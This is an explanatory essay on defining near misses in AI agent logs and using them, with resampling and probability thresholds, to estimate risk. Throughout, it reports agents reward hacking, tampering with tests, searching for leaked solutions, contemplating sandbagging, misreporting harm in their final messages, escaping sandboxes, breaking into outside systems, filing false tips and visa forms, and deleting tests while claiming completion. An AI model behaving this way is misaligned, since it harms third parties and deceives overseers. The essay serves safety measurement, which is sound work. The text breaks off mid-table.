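# Near misses in AI agent logs: how to define them, find them and use them to estimate risk

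## What a near miss is and why people count them

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Airlines, hospitals, nuclear plants and building sites have long kept records of them. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) also uses the term "close call", which its *Incident Investigation* guidance applies to events that might have hurt a worker "if the circumstances had been slightly different".

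Researchers and AI companies now look for similar events in the logs of AI agents. For example, an agent might issue a command that would have wiped a customer database if a permission check hadn't blocked it. People who study agents also count cases where an agent comes close to cheating on its task, even though nobody gets hurt, because cheating produces work that looks finished but isn't.

### Agents, trajectories and reward hacking

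An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools, such as a shell, a browser or a database. The model itself only turns text into more text. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) uses the word "harness" for the ordinary code around it. The harness sends the model the task and a list of tools. If the model's reply contains a tool call, the harness executes the call, adds the result to the history and sends the history back to the model. This repeats until a reply contains no tool call, and that reply becomes the final answer.

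A trajectory, also called a transcript or trace, is the logged record of one run. It includes the instructions, the model's reasoning text, the tool calls and their results. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes this record from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the run ends. For example, a flight-booking agent may report that the flight is booked when the database holds no reservation.

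An agent's final message is a particularly unreliable account of what happened. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) re-creates publicly reported agent incidents in simulated environments. The final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions (57%) with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and in 18 of 49 (37%) with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna.

Reward hacking means getting a good score on a task by a route the task's designers did not intend. It is very common in coding, because developers train and evaluate coding agents on tasks with automatic tests, and a passing test is a proxy for the working software they want. Gui's list of the usual hacks includes editing or deleting the tests, writing special cases for the inputs the tests use, and making the program exit early with a success signal.

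An invented example shows how a hack can go different ways. A shop's software charges the wrong postage. The developers ask an agent to repair the function that calculates it, and their one test checks that a 3 kg parcel to Norway costs 14.50. Three runs of the same agent might go like this:

- Hack completed: the agent adds a line that returns 14.50 whenever the parcel weighs 3 kg and the country is Norway. The test passes, and every other parcel still gets the wrong price.
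- Hack abandoned: the agent writes the same line, then notes in its reasoning text that other parcels would stay wrong, deletes the line and repairs the calculation. The test passes.
- Hack attempted without success: the agent tries to overwrite the test file with a version that accepts any price. The file is read-only, so the write fails, and the agent hands the function back unrepaired. The test fails.

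The completed hack and the honest repair receive the same score. Someone has to read the trajectories to tell them apart and to see that the other two runs were near misses.

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes a real example of each sort of near miss, both from tests of OpenAI's model o3. In one, o3's reasoning text included deliberation about underperforming on a capability assessment, but the model then returned an honest answer. In the other, o3 tried to solve a coding task by looking for a leaked solution in the metadata, but failed.

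Gui's experiment produced many failed attempts to find an existing fix. It gave coding models 20 tasks from three large open-source projects (Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM), with three runs per model on each task, inside a sandbox with no network access. Gui had also removed everything later than the task's starting point from the projects' version history, so the finished fix was not available. Nearly every model searched for it anyway, typically starting in the version history, then moving to the raw storage underneath and then to the rest of the disk. The searches failed in the sandbox, but Gui points out that on a developer's own workstation the same disk searches would reach home directories, other projects and credentials. These were test runs on tasks that Gui picked because they were hard enough to provoke hacking, so the results don't show how often models would do this in ordinary customer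 use.

Counts of completed hacks leave out near misses. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) ran eight frontier models on nine coding problems with faulty tests and found reward hacking in 85 of 360 baseline runs, or 23.6%. The models hard-coded an answer in 50 of those runs and tampered with the test files in 35. Gomez counts any run in which the model edited a test file as a hack, even if the submitted solution is correct. The blocked write in the postage example would not count, because the test file never changed. The deleted line would not count either, because the judge that looks for hard-coded answers reads only the final code.

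### From hazard to harm event

The most careful vocabulary for harm, as opposed to cheating, comes from work on incident reporting. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) draws on the safety-science literature to set out four stages, ordered by how close things have come to harm. The table paraphrases the definitions and illustrates them with an invented database agent.

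| Stage | Definition (after Wei and Heim) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Conditions or capabilities in a system that enable it to cause harm | The model can write commands that delete whole databases |
| Situation | A hazard exposed to an environment where it could cause harm | A company gives the agent a password to its live customer database |
| Near miss | An event in which the system's interaction with its environment could have caused harm but did not | The agent sends a delete command, and a permission check refuses it |
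| Harm event | An event in which the system did cause harm | The command runs and the customer records are gone |

Wei and Heim distinguish issues, which are standing conditions (hazards and situations), from incidents, which are events (near misses and harm events). People find issues by probing a system before anything goes wrong. They search logs for incidents, which can only turn up once the system has been running in its environment.

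The full definition of a near miss adds that harm fails to occur "generally due to some circumstances beyond the system's control". Wei and Heim's example fits this well: an AI system makes a political deepfake for a user, and social media platforms take it down before it spreads. The refused delete command also fits. The permission check that refused it is a barrier, which means anything that can stop an action from causing harm. An agent that drafts the delete command and then drops it fits poorly, because nothing outside the agent intervened. The word "generally" leaves some room for this, but a definition for agents has to cover both kinds of case explicitly. It also has to make clear what "could have" means for events that never happened.

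Organisations also disagree about what counts as an "incident". According to *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, uses the word only for events in which harm occurred, while other definitions include events that came close to causing harm. The refused delete command would therefore count as an incident under some definitions but not under the OECD's.

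### Why serious failures are hard to count

Serious harm by AI agents is rare. Counting incidents is the obvious way to learn how often it happens, but for most agents over most periods the count is zero, which is less informative than it looks.

Suppose an agent has completed $n$ runs without a serious failure, and each run independently carries the same unknown probability $p$ of one. The chance of a clean record is then $(1-p)^n$. To find the largest $p$ that the record leaves plausible, statisticians ask at what value of $p$ a record this clean would turn up only 5% of the time:

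$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The exact expression appears in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, a guide for small medical trials. The approximation, known as the "rule of three", works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended that surgeons reporting complication rates of zero use it for any series of more than 30 patients.

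If an agent completes 10 million runs without a serious failure, the rule of three gives an upper limit on its failure rate of 3 in 10 million, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a billion more runs would produce about 300 serious failures. If the true rate were 1 in 10 million, there would still be a 37% chance of seeing no failures in 10 million runs, so a clean record of that length can hardly rule out that rate. To show by this method that the rate is below 1 in a billion, a developer would need 3 billion runs without a failure.

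The limit is also only as reliable as the record it is based on. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods paper on medical side effects, recommends asking two questions whenever a study reports zero events: how thorough was the search for them, and how many patients did the researchers follow, for how long? For agents, the thoroughness of the search is its recall, the share of real cases that it finds. If reviewers would notice only half of all serious failures, the limit for 10 million clean runs doubles to 6 in 10 million. The number of patients corresponds to exposure, the amount of activity in which a failure could have occurred, measured in runs or tool calls. Exposure is hard to determine because the calculation assumes that every run carries the same risk. A new model version or tool can change that risk, and then, strictly speaking, the count starts again.

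People count near misses because they are much more common than harmful events. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. They also cite an estimate that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harmful events. If one agent run in 10,000 contained a near miss, 10 million runs would contain about 1,000. Random variation in a count that size is around 3%, so a developer could detect a doubling of the rate from one month to the next even if no serious failures occurred.

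### Learning what to fix and estimating risk

People collect near misses for two purposes, which they often fail to separate. One is to find out what to fix. OSHA's guidance is entirely about this purpose, and it advises investigators to look past the immediate mistake and ask why someone skipped a procedure, whether production pressure played a part, or whether the procedure was out of date. A single case can be enough. If a permission check blocks one delete command, engineers may learn that the agent holds a password it doesn't need, and they can remove it without knowing how often such commands occur.

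A few cases can also reveal a pattern. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) audits 22 incidents in which agents' actions had effects outside their permitted scope. In six of them, the agents had tasks that were impossible without leaving that scope, and the developers themselves gave this as a cause. In runs at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, a misconfigured prompt gave the agent the false impression that its task had no solution. The lesson is to check that tasks are solvable and tell the agent so. It remains valid even though nine of the 22 reports don't contain enough information to tell whether the permitted route could have worked.

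The other purpose is to estimate risk, and for that the same 22 incidents are nearly useless. Nobody knows how many runs they came from, or how many similar events went unreported. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* gives a similar warning about its own catalogue, which draws on public reports and so probably over-represents the incidents that people write about. Drug regulators face the same problem with side effects that doctors and patients report voluntarily. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes regulatory guidance that advises against using rates from such reports to set a side effect's official frequency. Estimating risk requires a rate, which is the number of events found by a search with known recall, divided by a known exposure.

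Controlled experiments can supply both, but the rates apply only to the conditions tested. Gomez's 23.6% comes from problems with faulty tests; on a comparison set with sound tests, hacking was close to zero. Neither figure is the rate for a paying customer, whose mix of sound and faulty tests nobody has measured. Within an experiment, though, rates can show whether a fix works, which vivid cases cannot. When Gomez gave the agents a written policy against hacking and a tool for reporting faulty tests, the share of runs with a hack fell from 23.6% to 5.3%.

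Near misses are useful for learning, but whether they help estimate risk depends on whether a higher near-miss rate means that serious failure is more likely. Safety managers in other industries have often assumed that it does, following the "accident triangle", the old idea that serious accidents fall when minor ones do. That assumption is doubtful for agents because the near-miss count can rise when risk does not. A better log search raises the count without changing the agent's behaviour. A new permission check can raise it while making the agent safer, because commands that used to cause harm are now refused.

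The comparison can mislead even when the counting is perfect. Suppose agent A makes a dangerous attempt in 1 run out of 100, and its barriers let through 1 in 100,000 of those attempts. It causes harm about once in 10 million runs. Agent B makes a dangerous attempt in only 1 run out of 1,000, but its barriers let through 1 in 1,000, so it causes harm about once in a million runs. Agent B has a tenth as many near misses but ten times the risk. This happens because the agents differ in their conditional harm probability, the chance that harm follows once a run has reached a given point, here the dangerous attempt. If that probability is roughly the same across agents and over time, near-miss rates track risk. If it varies as much as it does between A and B, a lower near-miss rate can accompany a higher risk. Finding out which case is closer to the truth requires records of both near misses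 and serious failures from the same agents.

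## When an agent "almost" did something: competing definitions

Wei and Heim offer "could have caused harm but did not" as a working definition, and they do not claim that it can be turned into a procedure. "Could have" is too broad on its own, because an agent with a shell and a live password could have destroyed something in every run. Some further condition has to separate the runs that came close to harm from those in which the agent merely had the means to cause it. Proposals for that condition disagree mostly about whether a barrier, the agent itself or chance prevented the harm.

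### Seven kinds of event

The clearest candidate for a near miss is an action that a barrier blocks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for models trying to escape a test environment. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a human. The agent has already done its part in causing the harm, so we can learn as much about it from the attempt as from a success. But spam filters routinely block enormous numbers of malicious emails, and few people would call each one a near miss. *Close Calls in Cyberspace* (Van Steen, Wolbers and Del-Real, 2026), a Leiden University paper on cyberattacks, counts an automatic block as a near miss only if the system that made it was the last barrier or close to the last. That seems right for agents too, so a log entry should record which barriers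 remained.

Cases in which the agent starts a harmful action and then stops itself are harder to classify. Developers want agents to notice mistakes and stop, so counting every such stop makes a careful agent look worse than it is. But some stops are unreliable. In one 2026 incident at Anthropic, an internal research model broke into outside accounts during a cybersecurity exercise and stopped when it realised they were real. When Anthropic reran the model from points in that run, it usually kept attacking. A stop that occurs in only a minority of reruns is luck, so the event should count as a near miss, whereas an event in which the agent stops in 999 reruns out of 1,000 should count only if the harm at stake is extreme. The Anthropic incident was already a harm event because the break-in had happened, so it was a near miss only for the further damage the attack could have done.

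An attempt can also fail because the agent isn't good enough. For example, an agent might try to break out of its sandbox with an exploit that doesn't compile. If the exploit would fail the same way every time, the agent didn't come close to escaping. The argument for counting the attempt anyway is that the next model may be just as inclined to try and much better at succeeding. Van Steen and colleagues count the human equivalent, an attacker whose malware doesn't suit the victim's software, but warn that such outcomes can create a false sense of security. For agents, it makes more sense to log these as failed attempts, leave them out of the current model's near-miss count, and reassess them when a stronger model arrives.

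Sometimes the action goes through and only luck prevents harm. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to make up and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a page about an unsolved homicide, it submitted a tip claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. The model's instructions prohibited creating accounts, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms. According to the police, the tip was flagged as spam and never went to investigators.

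No Anthropic safeguard stopped the tip, so the case for counting it as a near miss is stronger than for an action that the company's own classifier blocks. But "near miss" may understate what happened. The tip was a near miss if the harm in question is detectives pursuing an innocent person, but the harm did occur if it consists of police receiving a false statement about a murder.

A safeguard can also be missing without any agent exploiting the gap. For example, a sandbox meant to be offline might have an internet connection for a month without any agent trying to use it. In Wei and Heim's terms, this is a situation, because no event occurred. Counting it as a near miss would also require deciding whether to count it once, once per day or once per run. It is better to record it as a condition, with its duration and the number of runs that took place under it. When Anthropic scanned its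 recent internal evaluations, it found that models had made use of various sandbox misconfigurations, without compromising outside systems. Those cases are events, and they are near misses if the models could plausibly have gone on to do damage.

The weakest definition counts any case where an agent mentions a harmful option in its reasoning text. A mention shows that the model came up with the option, but careful reasoning includes naming bad options in order to reject them. A developer could also lower the count by training the model to write less. Nor does the reasoning reliably predict what the agent will do next. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 sessions of real coding work and found agents that reasoned that they shouldn't disable tests and then quietly disabled them. A mention is therefore not a near miss by itself, but it is a good place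 to start looking for one.

An ordinary refusal shouldn't count either. If a user asks for help with stealing passwords and the model declines, the agent has taken no step towards harm and would almost certainly decline again. Counting refusals would mostly measure how often users ask for bad things, so the number of near misses could rise even if the model's behaviour stayed the same. But a refusal that turns into compliance in four out of ten reruns should count as a lucky stop.

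### What makes an outcome close

Most of these verdicts depend on a judgement about what would have happened if things had gone slightly differently. *Propensities and Counterfactuals: The Loser That Almost Won* (Kahneman and Varey, 1990), a psychology paper on how people make such judgements, distinguishes two ways of judging how likely an outcome was. A disposition is based on what one knew before the episode began, and a propensity is based on cues from the episode as it unfolded. Saying that something "almost" happened requires a strong propensity. For example, an outsider who leads a race until the last stride almost wins, but a favourite who stumbles at the start and finishes tenth doesn't, despite having had a strong disposition to win.

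For agents, this means that a run is a near miss only if it reached a state from which the harmful action had become likely. A model that deletes the wrong thing once in every 10,000 runs has a known disposition to do so, but that doesn't make each of the other 9,999 runs a near miss.

Kahneman and Varey were describing perception and language, though, and people can misjudge how close an event came to happening. A lottery ticket one digit off the winning number feels close, but it had the same chance of winning as any other. Similarly, a command to wipe a disk looks alarming in a log even if the agent sent it to a machine that can't execute it. An agent that quietly reads a file of passwords may have come much closer to causing damage.

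Some philosophers would measure closeness by how little would have had to change. Duncan Pritchard's *Risk* (2015) compares two bombs with the same tiny chance of exploding. One explodes if a certain set of lottery numbers comes up, and the other only if several bizarre events all occur. Pritchard argues that the lottery bomb is riskier because the world in which it explodes is so similar to ours, with only a few balls falling differently.

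This idea is useful for deciding what to fix. If a delete command failed only because the agent got one character of the table's name wrong, engineers should know that the data had no other protection. The idea is much less useful for estimating risk, because degrees of similarity can't be added up to give an expected number of harm events, as probabilities can. For example, a thousand events that each had a 1% chance of ending in harm correspond to ten expected harm events.

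### A definition based on probability

The definition takes three choices. The first is a branch point, the step in the trajectory from which one asks what else could have happened. Next comes a specific harm event $H$, such as "the customer records are permanently lost". "Something bad happens" is too vague, as the false police tip showed. Finally, one decides what may vary after the branch point: the model's sampling (the random element in how a language model picks its words), the environment, the barriers, or some combination. Then

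$$p = P(H \mid \text{state at the branch point})$$

and the run is a near miss if $H$ did not occur and $p$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$.

Suppose an agent is tidying a company's database and wrongly concludes that the customer table is an unused copy. It then sends a delete command 30% of the time, and otherwise verifies first and discovers its mistake. A permission check blocks 99% of these commands and misses the rest, for example when the command is buried in a longer script. If the deletion goes through, there is a 50% chance that no usable backup exists. In the actual run, the agent sent the command and the permission check blocked it.

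| Branch point | Check refuses every time, as it did in this run | Check works as installed | Check removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agent writes the command | 0 | 0.30 × 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.0015 | 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15 |
| After it sends the command, before the check acts | 0 | 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.005 | 0.50 |

If holding the barrier fixed means that the check must do exactly what it did in this run, $p$ is zero, and no blocked action could ever be a near miss. If it means that the check stays in place with its usual failure rate, $p$ is small, and removing the check multiplies it by 100. The agent did the same thing in every column, but with a threshold of 0.01, the run is a near miss only if the check is removed.

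The two treatments of the barrier measure different things, so neither is the correct one. $p$ describes the danger in the agent's behaviour if the check is removed, and the danger from the agent and its barriers together if the check works as installed. Customers care about the second figure. A record that gives only one of the figures is of little use unless it states which.

The branch point matters too. In the example, moving it by one step more than triples $p$. To keep people from choosing whichever point suits them, one could use the highest value that $p$ reaches anywhere in the run. If the barriers work as installed and the probabilities are accurate, this rule has a convenient consequence. Every run that ends in harm crosses the threshold on the way, since $p$ is 1 once the harm has occurred. Of all the runs that cross it, at least a share $\tau$ must end in harm, because that was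 their probability of harm when they crossed. The near misses are the rest, so in the long run

$$\frac{\text{near misses}}{\text{harm events}} \le \frac{1-\tau}{\tau}.$$

A threshold of 0.01 therefore allows at most 99 near misses for every harm event. Wei and Heim cite an estimate of up to 300, which would require a threshold of about 1 in 300 or lower. There is no such limit when the calculation leaves out the barriers, which is why the invented agent A in the previous section could make 100,000 dangerous attempts for each one that caused harm.

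Researchers can identify lucky stops by letting the model's sampling vary, and can estimate $p$ for them by rerunning the model. Cases like the false police tip require the environment to vary, because another police force might have had a worse spam filter. Varying the environment is probably the most contestable part of the definition, since almost any run becomes a near miss if researchers are free to imagine an environment without backups or passwords. A reasonable restriction is to vary the environment only across settings where people actually use the agent, weighted by how often they use it in each.

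The probability threshold for counting an event as a near miss has to be lower for worse harms. Suppose losing the customer table would cost $1 million and losing a scratch file would cost $100. A 0.005 chance of losing the table has an expected cost of $5,000, and a 0.5 chance of losing the scratch file has an expected cost of $50. A single threshold of 0.01 would discard the first event and keep the second. Weighting each near miss by $p$ times severity would not fix this, because the first event would already be missing from the data.

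### Formal accounts of harm

The definition so far takes for granted that everyone knows what counts as harm. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual Harm*, define it by comparison with a default action, meaning what would otherwise have happened. In simplified form, the harm done by action $a$ with outcome $y$ is

$$h(a,y) = \sum_{y^*} P(y^*_{\bar a} \mid a, y)\,\max\{0,\ U(y^*) - U(y)\}$$

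where $\bar a$ is the default action, $y^*$ is an outcome it might have produced, and $U$ is the value of an outcome. The $\max$ prevents benefits in some cases from cancelling out harm in others.

Their medical example shows why that matters. Half of the patients with some disease survive untreated. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the others. A second cures 80% and kills 20% through an allergic reaction. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive. But the second kills some patients who would have lived without it, about 10% of the total, while the first kills nobody.

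Defining harm relative to a default is useful because the choice of default changes what counts as harm. If a company tells an agent to delete 500 expired accounts and it does so, it has destroyed 500 accounts compared with doing nothing, but harmed nobody compared with what an employee would have done with the same instructions. Any count of near misses relies on a default like these, though it is usually unstated.

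As it stands, however, the formula gives zero for most near misses, because it evaluates only the outcome that actually happened. When the permission check refuses the delete command, that outcome is just as good as if the agent had done nothing. Averaging $h$ over all the outcomes that were possible at the branch point fixes this. If only one harm was possible, and the default would have avoided it, the average is $p$ times severity. So the weight proposed above has a decent theoretical basis, because it is the expected counterfactual harm at the branch point.

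*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) starts from a problem with simple comparisons of this kind. Suppose the agent deletes the customer table at 2:00, and a faulty clean-up script would have deleted it at 2:05 anyway. Comparing final outcomes shows no harm, because the table is lost either way. For an action to count as harm, the paper requires that it actually caused the outcome, that some alternative action would have led to a better one, and that the outcome falls below a default level of wellbeing. On this account, the agent did cause harm, provided that losing the table falls below the default.

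Near misses have the reverse problem. Suppose the permission check refuses the agent's command at 2:00 and the script deletes the table at 2:05. If $H$ is "the customer table is lost", then $H$ occurred, so the agent's attempt isn't counted as a near miss, even though the script caused the loss. Defining $H$ as "this run causes the loss of the table" solves this. The full causal account is much harder to apply because it needs a model of which variables affect which others. An engineer could write one for a permission check and a backup, but not for a language model working on the open internet.

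### Definitions in use

Existing definitions are looser. Wei and Heim's is effects-based, meaning it depends on what happened or could have happened, not on anyone's intentions. It is also broad, because their list of harms includes damage to legal rights and to the public interest. The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, has a narrower definition. In van Steen and colleagues' paraphrase, a near miss is an event that could have compromised the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services but "was successfully prevented or did not materialize". The phrase "did not materialize" extends the definition to events where only luck prevented harm, as well as those stopped by a barrier. Neither definition includes a threshold for "could have".

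Van Steen and colleagues themselves sort near misses by what prevented the harm, which was either a human or a system, and either active or passive:

- Human, active: during the 2016 theft from Bangladesh Bank, a Deutsche Bank employee noticed "foundation" misspelled as "fandation" in a payment order and queried it, which prevented further losses of about $850–870 million.
- Human, passive: an employee believes a phishing email but is too busy to answer and forgets about it.
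- System, active: antivirus software isolates a virus.
- System, passive: an attack fails because the software it targets hasn't received its latest update.

The paper questions how much an organisation should learn from the passive kinds of near miss, where things went right by coincidence. It recommends starting with active near misses because they are easier to monitor, but also argues that leaving out the passive ones would bias learning towards whatever is visible. For agents, the argument for including passive near misses seems stronger. The false police tip was at least partly a matter of luck, and it revealed a gap in the instructions that no blocked action had revealed.

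The scheme assumes an outside attacker and inside defenders, which doesn't suit agents well, because an agent that stops itself both creates the danger and averts it. Classifying such a case as an active system near miss would put it in the same category as those stopped by antivirus software, and a developer reading the totals couldn't tell whether the barriers or the model had prevented the harm. A separate category for cases where the agent stops itself would fix this.

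### Two cases on live websites

In October 2026 Anthropic told the US State Department that one of its models had submitted visa applications through the department's public website during testing. A department official said that there were 19 applications in August and one in May, that the department processed none of them, and that its systems were not compromised (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that the applications were incomplete and that the model submitted them after practice environments had failed to load. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) does not name the organisations involved, but it includes a category for sensitive forms that Claude submitted on real websites when it should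 not have. It describes the impact of all cases found so far as minimal.

The other case comes from a Trajectory Labs test in which agents probed the live website of Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. Probing a website means sending it requests to find out how it works and where it might be weak. This can be the first step of an attack or lead nowhere.

| Definition | Visa applications | Probing of Epoch AI's website |
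|---|---|---|
| Wei and Heim | Harm event if false filings damage the public interest; otherwise a near miss | Near miss if the probing could have damaged the site or exposed data, and did not |
| NIS2 | Near miss only if the filings could have compromised the department's data or services | Near miss if the probing could have led to a compromise, and did not |
| Van Steen and colleagues | Depends on who or what kept the forms from being processed | Active if someone or something blocked the agents; passive if they simply found no way in |
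| Probability-based | Near miss for wasted staff time, but hardly for a wrongly issued visa | Depends on whether $p$ covers this website alone or others like it |

Wei and Heim's definition doesn't settle how to classify the visa forms because people disagree about whether they did harm. The State Department official stressed that nothing was processed or hacked. The White House task force on AI called the events "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems" and demanded that Anthropic provide remediation to those affected. Someone who considers a false filing harmful in itself will count 20 harm events, while someone who looks only at the consequences will count 20 near misses, or possibly none.

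The chance of harm is easier to judge when $H$ is specific. If $H$ is "the department issues a visa to a person who doesn't exist", the chance was close to zero even after the model had submitted the forms, because the forms were incomplete and applicants normally also have to pay a fee and attend an interview. If $H$ is "an official spends an hour on a false application", the chance was much higher and the severity much lower. The figure of 20 may also overstate the number of distinct near misses. If a single fault in the test set-up produced all 19 of the August applications, they count as one repeated near miss for the purpose of learning what to fix.

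Whether the agents' probing of Epoch AI's website was a near miss depends on which environments $p$ includes. If the site had no weakness that the agents could have used, then $p$ for that site was close to zero, however determined they were. But the agents presumably didn't know that in advance, and if they probed a thousand other websites the same way, they would eventually find a weak one. Epoch AI has good reason to care only about its own site, but the agents' developer should average $p$ over all the sites they might visit, and the probing could then easily be a near miss.

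### Reward hacks that earn nothing

Reward hacking fits this framework if $H$ is an undeserved score. In the previous section's postage example, the agent's failed attempt to overwrite a read-only test file is then a near miss, because the agent got no credit for it.

There is a serious argument for classing an agent's blocked attempt to cheat as a failure rather than a near miss. Many evaluators want to know whether the agent will try to cheat, and the attempt shows that it will, whether or not it succeeds. Similarly, an exam candidate caught with hidden notes has already cheated. A blocked attempt to delete customer records is different because the customers are unharmed.

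Both descriptions are right, for different purposes. An unrewarded hack should count as a full failure, the same as a rewarded one, when the aim is to measure how often the agent tries to cheat, and as a near miss when the aim is to judge how far to trust the scores. The difference between rewarded and unrewarded hacks matters most in training, where only a rewarded hack makes the model more likely to hack again. A developer who counted them together could not tell whether training was teaching the model to cheat.

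Defining $H$ by the score also reclassifies some runs that Gomez counts as completed hacks, namely those in which the model edited a test file but solved the problem correctly. The model deserved to pass, so it received no undeserved score. Such a run is a failure when counting attempts, but at most a near miss when counting wrong scores.

Ordinary customer use has no score, but an agent can similarly get credit it didn't earn if the user believes the work is finished when it isn't. In one session Zhang describes, the agent had to update a project's integration tests. It deleted one test that it had failed to convert, mentioned this in its reasoning, and then reported the conversion as complete with a tick mark. This is a near miss if the user notices the missing test before accepting the work. Otherwise, the project has lost a test that might have caught a real fault.

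## Rerunning the model from the point where it stopped

*Calibration Is Not Control* (2026) points out that ordinary logs show only the outcome of the action the agent took. To estimate $p$, the probability of harm from a branch point, researchers also need to see where the alternatives could lead, so they put the model back at that point and let it continue many times. They call this resampling.

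### How resampling works

Take the invented database agent again, which has wrongly concluded that the customer table is an unused copy and now has a 30% chance of sending a delete command. A researcher who doesn't know the 30% could estimate it like this:

1. Cut the trajectory at the branch point and give the model everything it had seen up to then, with nothing added.
2. Let it continue with a fresh random seed. When it calls a tool, either execute the call in a restored copy of the environment or have another model make up a plausible result.
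3. Grade the continuation: did the agent send the command or not?
4. Repeat $m$ times and count the $k$ continuations in which it did.

The estimate is $\hat p = k/m$, with a standard error of about $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/m}$. If $\hat p$ is 30%, the standard error is 4.6 percentage points with 100 continuations and 16 points with 8. If 24 continuations all turn out harmless, $p$ could still be as high as about 12%.

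Restoring the environment is hard. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) did it for coding agents by starting a fresh copy of the system, re-executing the recorded commands in order, and comparing each output and the set of changed files with the record. They ignored differences in things like timestamps but dropped runs with any other mismatch, which were about a quarter of the total. *RESCUE* (2026), which applies the method to robots, similarly requires a restored run to reproduce the original, with random disturbances switched off, before anyone interprets the outcomes. Because it has few continuations per branch point, it also reports a cautious lower estimate of the chance of success. For the chance of harm, the cautious choice would be an upper estimate.

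### A stop that seldom happened again

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the best-documented use of resampling on a real incident. The incidents took place in cybersecurity tests without the safeguards that customers' models have, so the paper's figures don't describe ordinary use. In each test, a Claude model had to break into a target machine and retrieve a secret. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

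In one of these tests, the target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. The internal research model mentioned earlier went looking for it and reached the real internet. The model used about 50,000 tokens (word fragments) to consider whether this internet was real, and concluded that it was a sealed replica. It then scanned the network addresses around its old target and assumed the machines there were other competitors' targets. It broke into one, downloaded files and planted a remote-control script. At action 1,238 it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

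The break-in was already a harm event, so the open question is how close the model came to doing further harm.

Anthropic reran the model from that point for up to 10 actions at a time, and the model backed off in only 5.5% of the continuations. When Anthropic reran the earlier deliberation, the model wrongly concluded that the internet was simulated 75% of the time.

Anthropic doesn't state how many reruns the 5.5% comes from. If 11 of 200 reruns ended in a stop, the 95% confidence interval would be about 3% to 10%. That would be narrow enough to call the stop lucky, but too wide to tell us much about how long the attack would otherwise have lasted.

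The model carried on with the attack in the other 94.5% of continuations, but that figure isn't the probability of further harm, because an attack can fail. The model had already tried to get into several neighbouring systems and got into only one. To estimate $p$ for a specific harm, such as "the model breaks into another company's account", someone would have to grade the continuations for that event. Still, the run would count as a near miss for further harm unless $p$ were a tiny fraction of 94.5%.

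### How long the attack might have lasted

A low chance of stopping within 10 actions doesn't mean the model would have gone on for long. According to Anthropic, the model will probably stop eventually if it decides more or less afresh each time, but it could continue indefinitely if its decisions are strongly correlated. Anthropic is unsure which is closer to the truth.

If every window of 10 actions carries an independent 5.5% chance of a stop, the chance that the model is still attacking after $n$ windows is

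$$0.945^n,$$

which falls to one half at about 12 windows, or 120 actions. With the interval from the invented 200 reruns, the halfway point could be anywhere from 7 to 22 windows.

At the other extreme, something fixed at the start of each continuation might determine whether it ever stops, so that 5.5% stop in the first window and the rest never do. The table adds an invented middle case in which half of the continuations have an 11% chance of stopping in each window and the other half never stop. All three cases fit the 5.5% equally well.

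| Actions after the branch point | Still attacking, independent windows | Still attacking, half can never stop | Still attacking, settled at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94.5% | 94.5% | 94.5% |
| 120 | 51% | 62% | 94.5% |
| 500 | 6% | 50% | 94.5% |

Assuming independence is optimistic here. If some continuations stop more readily than others, those drop out early, and the ones that remain are less likely to stop.

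There is some reason to doubt that the windows are independent in this case. The model never stopped when Anthropic replaced the company's name with a fictitious one, so the chance of stopping depended on the name. The 5.5% therefore applies to a moment when the model had strong evidence in front of it. The next window might have contained none, or it might have contained more, which would have raised the chance. Reruns of 100 actions or more would help to settle this, because we could see whether the share stopping in each window falls over time. An outside limit would presumably have ended the run eventually anyway, as in two of the other incidents, where one session timed out and the other used up its token budget.

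### Changing what the model sees or thinks

Anthropic also edited the record before rerunning the model. For the internal research model, it changed the evidence or inserted a statement at the start of the model's reasoning. For Claude Mythos 5, it inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside machines had installed it.

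| Model and branch point | Edit | Share that stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Internal research model, where it had recognised the company | None | 5.5% |
| | Company's name replaced with a fictitious one | 0% |
| | Inserted thought: the internet is simulated | 0% |
| | Inserted thought: neutral | 14% |
| | Inserted thought: the situation is real | 100% |
| Claude Mythos 5, near its harmful actions | No reminder | 0% |
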